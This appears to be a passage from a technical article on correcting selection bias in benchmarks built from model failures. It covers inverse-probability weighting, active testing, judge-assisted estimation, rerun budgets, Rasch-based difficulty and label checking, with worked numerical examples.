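Weighting can't recover a case that had no chance of inclusion. In a pure failure set, π is 0 for every pass, so reweighting the failures can't show what the passes look like. Without the passes, we would know only that 90 failures have the feature and that any number of the 820 passes might, so the feature's share of the 1,000-case pool could be anything from 9% to 91%. A random sample of 50 passes would typically narrow this to within about 9 points of the true share.

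Very small inclusion probabilities are nearly as bad. Suppose a collector runs each prompt five times and keeps it if at least three runs fail. A prompt with failure probability p then has the inclusion probability

π = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A prompt with failure probability p = 0.9 has a 99% chance of being kept, but one with p = 0.1 has only a 0.86% chance. Of 900 prompts with p = 0.1, the collector would keep about eight, and each would need a weight of 117. The weighted count would be 900 on average but would typically be off by more than 300. The collector would also have to know p for each prompt to calculate the weights.

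### Choosing hard cases on purpose

If a model rarely fails, a random sample contains few failures, and having experts score the sample is expensive. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to select more informative cases. The method uses a second model, called a surrogate, to predict where the tested model is likely to be wrong, then draws cases at random, with a higher probability for the likely errors.

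A plain average over these cases would overestimate the error rate. To remove the bias, Kossen and colleagues use weights that Farquhar and others had developed for choosing training data. If N is the size of the pool, M the number of cases to label, and q the probability of drawing the chosen case at step m, its weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

If every remaining case is equally likely to be drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A case twice as likely to be drawn gets a weight of about one half when M is much smaller than N. The draw has to be random, because if a researcher always picks the cases that look hardest, the others have no chance of inclusion, and weighting fails for the same reason as in a failure set.

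In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation active testing requires, making it practical for language models. Their surrogate model needs only a few labelled examples in its prompt and can be much smaller than the tested model. For example, they used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to help test the 70-billion-parameter version. On four text classification tasks, the median error of the estimates was 32% lower than with the same number of randomly chosen labels.

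One combination of model and dataset did poorly, which Berrada and colleagues traced to a large number of wrong labels. The weighting may explain this. When the surrogate predicts that a model will get a case right, the case is unlikely to be drawn, so it has a large weight if it is. If its label is wrong, the model appears to make a serious error, and the large weight magnifies that error. Active testing therefore doesn't protect against wrong labels.

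Large weights also cause trouble when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of Berrada and colleagues' method did no better than random sampling on four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident about questions that the tested model found uncertain. Liu and colleagues' alternative gives all the questions in a group the same weight:

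1. The surrogate answers every question ten times.
2. The method sorts the questions into five groups by how much these answers vary in meaning.
3. It draws questions at random from each group, at a higher rate from groups where the surrogate's answers disagree more.
4. It weights each drawn question by the size of its group divided by the number drawn from it.

The third step approximates Neyman allocation, which draws from each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its scores. Suppose a model fails 5% of 800 easy questions and 50% of 200 hard ones, and experts can score 100 answers. Neyman allocation assigns 64 to the easy group and 36 to the hard one. This reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate by 37% compared with 100 random questions. An 80–20 split, based only on group size, reduces it by 27%.

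With 70 labels, Liu and colleagues' method had a squared error up to 28% lower than random sampling. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. The improvement may come mostly from the grouping, because the method limits how much sampling rates differ between groups. The estimated standard deviations can't exceed 0.5, and the method adds 0.75 to each, so the sampling rate in one group is at most about 1.7 times the rate in another. Adding 0.75 also keeps the weights from becoming very large.

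Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, save labels without favouring hard cases. Experts score a random part of the pool, and a cheaper scorer, such as a language model acting as a judge, scores all of it. For a failure rate, the estimate is

experts' rate in the part − β × (judge's rate in the part − judge's rate in the pool)

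Suppose experts mark 30% of 100 random answers as failures, while the judge marks 36% of those answers and 30% of the whole pool, so the 100 answers were probably worse than average. If β is 0.7, the estimated failure rate for the pool falls from 30% to 30 − 0.7 × (36 − 30), or 25.8%. A judge that is too strict doesn't bias the result, because its strictness affects both of its rates.

The method makes each expert label worth 1/(1 − (1 − π)R²) labels, where π is the share of cases the experts score and R² is the share of the variation in their scores that the judge explains. With π = 0.1 and R² = 0.5, 100 labels are worth about 182. Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.7 to 11 times on eight benchmarks. By the formula, even a gain of 2.7 requires the judge's scores to explain more than 60% of the variation, which may be difficult on questions chosen because models fail them.

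### Fresh runs and failure probabilities

Researchers can correct for chance failures by selecting cases with one set of runs and reporting results from another. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, 180 failed once and about 90 of those failed again, so the unbiased failure rate for the 180 is 50%. Researchers should not discard the 90 that passed and call the rest fully reproducible, because the second run would then be part of the selection, and only 82% of the remaining prompts would fail a third time.

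Measuring the gain from choosing the better of two options also requires fresh runs. Zhang and Long tested a rule that loads or withholds an agent's skills for each task, depending on which had scored higher. The rule scored 5.2 points higher than always loading skills on the runs used to make the choice, but 1.6 points lower on held-out runs.

Several fresh runs of each case give an estimate of its failure probability, but the estimate is very uncertain if there are only a few runs. If a case fails in 3 of 5 runs, the estimate is 60%, and the exact 95% interval is 15% to 95%. The interval excludes any failure probability that would give three or more failures, or three or fewer, less than a 2.5% chance. With 24 failures in 40 runs, the estimate is still 60%, but the interval narrows to 43% to 75%. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses 40 runs for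 every combination of model and question.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Five runs with deterministic kernels and the same seed are one run repeated. The intervals also assume that the runs played no part in selecting the case. If a screen kept the case because at least three of five runs failed, the 60% is probably too high.

The rest of the pool can improve the estimate of a prompt's failure probability. Our 1,000 prompts consist of 100 with a failure probability of 0.9 and 900 with 0.1. If we ran each prompt five times, about 7.3 prompts from each group would fail exactly three times. A prompt with three failures is therefore equally likely to come from either group. Its expected failure probability is 0.5, although no prompt in the pool has a probability near that.

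### More cases or more runs?

The best way to divide a fixed number of runs depends on the question. Suppose we want the average failure rate of a large pool, and we run n random cases k times each. The variance of the estimate is

Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nk)

More cases reduce both terms, while more runs per case reduce only the second. If new cases require no extra resources, one run per case is best. The table shows this for 1,000 runs on a large pool with the same mix of failure probabilities as the 1,000 prompts.

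| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 20 | 3.5 |

New cases are often expensive, however, because someone has to write the question or check the reference answer. If a case costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per case is

k = √(c × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p))

In this pool, E[p(1 − p)] is 0.09 and Var(p) is 0.0576. If a checked question costs as much as 16 runs, five runs per question is best.

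Two runs per case are enough to estimate what fraction of failures would recur. The estimate is twice the number of cases that failed both times, divided by the total number of failures across the two runs. When we ran the 1,000 prompts twice, 90 prompts failed both times and there were 360 failures, which gives 180/360, or 50%.

Judging individual cases takes many more runs, so it makes sense to run every prompt once and then rerun only the failures. Running all 1,000 prompts once and the 180 failures four more times takes 1,720 runs, whereas running every prompt five times takes 5,000. However, about ten of the 100 prompts that nearly always fail will pass the first run and be missed.

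Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. Zhang and Long estimate how large a loss on a single task must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time. If each of 18 agent configurations is run three times per condition, or 108 runs in all, the loss must be about 24 points. With ten runs per condition, or 360 in all, it must be about 13 points.

### A separate model for reporting

The simplest remedy for filter-model bias is to report results only for models that took no part in the filtering, ideally from other families.

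If the ranking has to include the filter model, the discarded cases can again help correct the bias. In the earlier example, models A and B were both 80% accurate on 1,000 questions, but B scored 50% on A's 200 failures while A scored zero. B would score 87.5% on the 800 questions that A passed. Weighting B's two scores by each subset's share of the pool gives 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 87.5, or 80%, which is B's true accuracy. If B were tested on only a random 200 of those 800 questions, the weighted estimate would usually be within about 3 points of its true accuracy. However, this estimate measures performance on the full pool, not on hard questions alone.

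Wang and colleagues try to keep the comparison fair by estimating how hard each question is. They use the Rasch model, in which a model with ability θ passes a question of difficulty β with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Nine reference models determine each question's difficulty. A question stays in the set if at least one of them passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. A new model receives an ability score instead of a raw pass rate, so harder questions don't automatically lower its score. If the questions are all too easy or too hard for a new model, the system searches for others that the model passes about half the time, and the nine reference models then determine their difficulty.

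The Rasch model assumes that a question that is harder for one model is harder for all of them. Filter-model bias arises because this isn't quite true. A search aimed at a new model may find questions that are unusually hard for that model in particular, which would make the model's ability score too low.

### Relabelling the survivors

People who check reference answers shouldn't see the models' answers, or they may adopt one that seems plausible. They should also check a random sample of the items that models passed, because a model can be marked right for repeating a wrong reference answer.

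Strict checking can remove most of a dataset. Guo started with 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong, and kept those that two independent relabellings both marked as showing only the labelled class. This left 444 photographs, or 8%. Another 36 classifiers averaged 22% accuracy on the original 5,735 and 44% on the 444. The remaining photographs were still hard, but half as many would have been enough to show that much of the original difficulty was not genuine.

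Estimating the share of wrong labels takes much less work than correcting them all. Checking 100 random survivors gives the share to within about 10 percentage points.

Models can do some of the checking, but their mistakes must be measured on similar cases. Guo used two models as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both said so. If the judges flag a share s of the labels, the estimated share of wrong labels is

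s × precision / recall

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges flag. On 301 photographs from ImageNet-Hard, the judges flagged 17% of the labels, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.40. Multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall gives an estimate of 32% wrong labels, which matches the human relabelling. On other photographs selected by failure screens, precision was 0.86 and recall was 0.68. Using those figures for ImageNet-Hard would have given only 21 or 22%. Recall was even lower on ImageNet-A, where the judges found one of the 14 wrong labels that a human volunteer had identified.

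### When only the failures are available

Anyone with a published failure set can relabel it to find how many labels are wrong, test other models on it to see how hard the cases are for them, and run the original model again, if it is still available, to see how many failures recur. These steps don't show how often the model fails or which features make failure more likely.

Answering those questions requires information about the cases the model passed, and getting it may mean rebuilding the pool and running the model on a random sample of it. Inverse-probability weighting also requires every case's inclusion probability, which nobody can reconstruct if the builder chose cases by hand. Active testing has to start from the pool because it is a method for choosing which cases to score.

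Totals for the pool are sometimes enough to correct the bias without any stored passes. Suppose a builder published the 180 failures and reported that the pool had an 18% failure rate and that 25.4% of its questions contained a negation. Half of the failures contain one, so by Bayes' rule the failure rate for questions with a negation is 0.5 × 0.18/0.254, or 35%, the same as in the case-control example. This works only for features that the builder counted in the full pool, so a researcher who thinks of a new feature later will need the passes.
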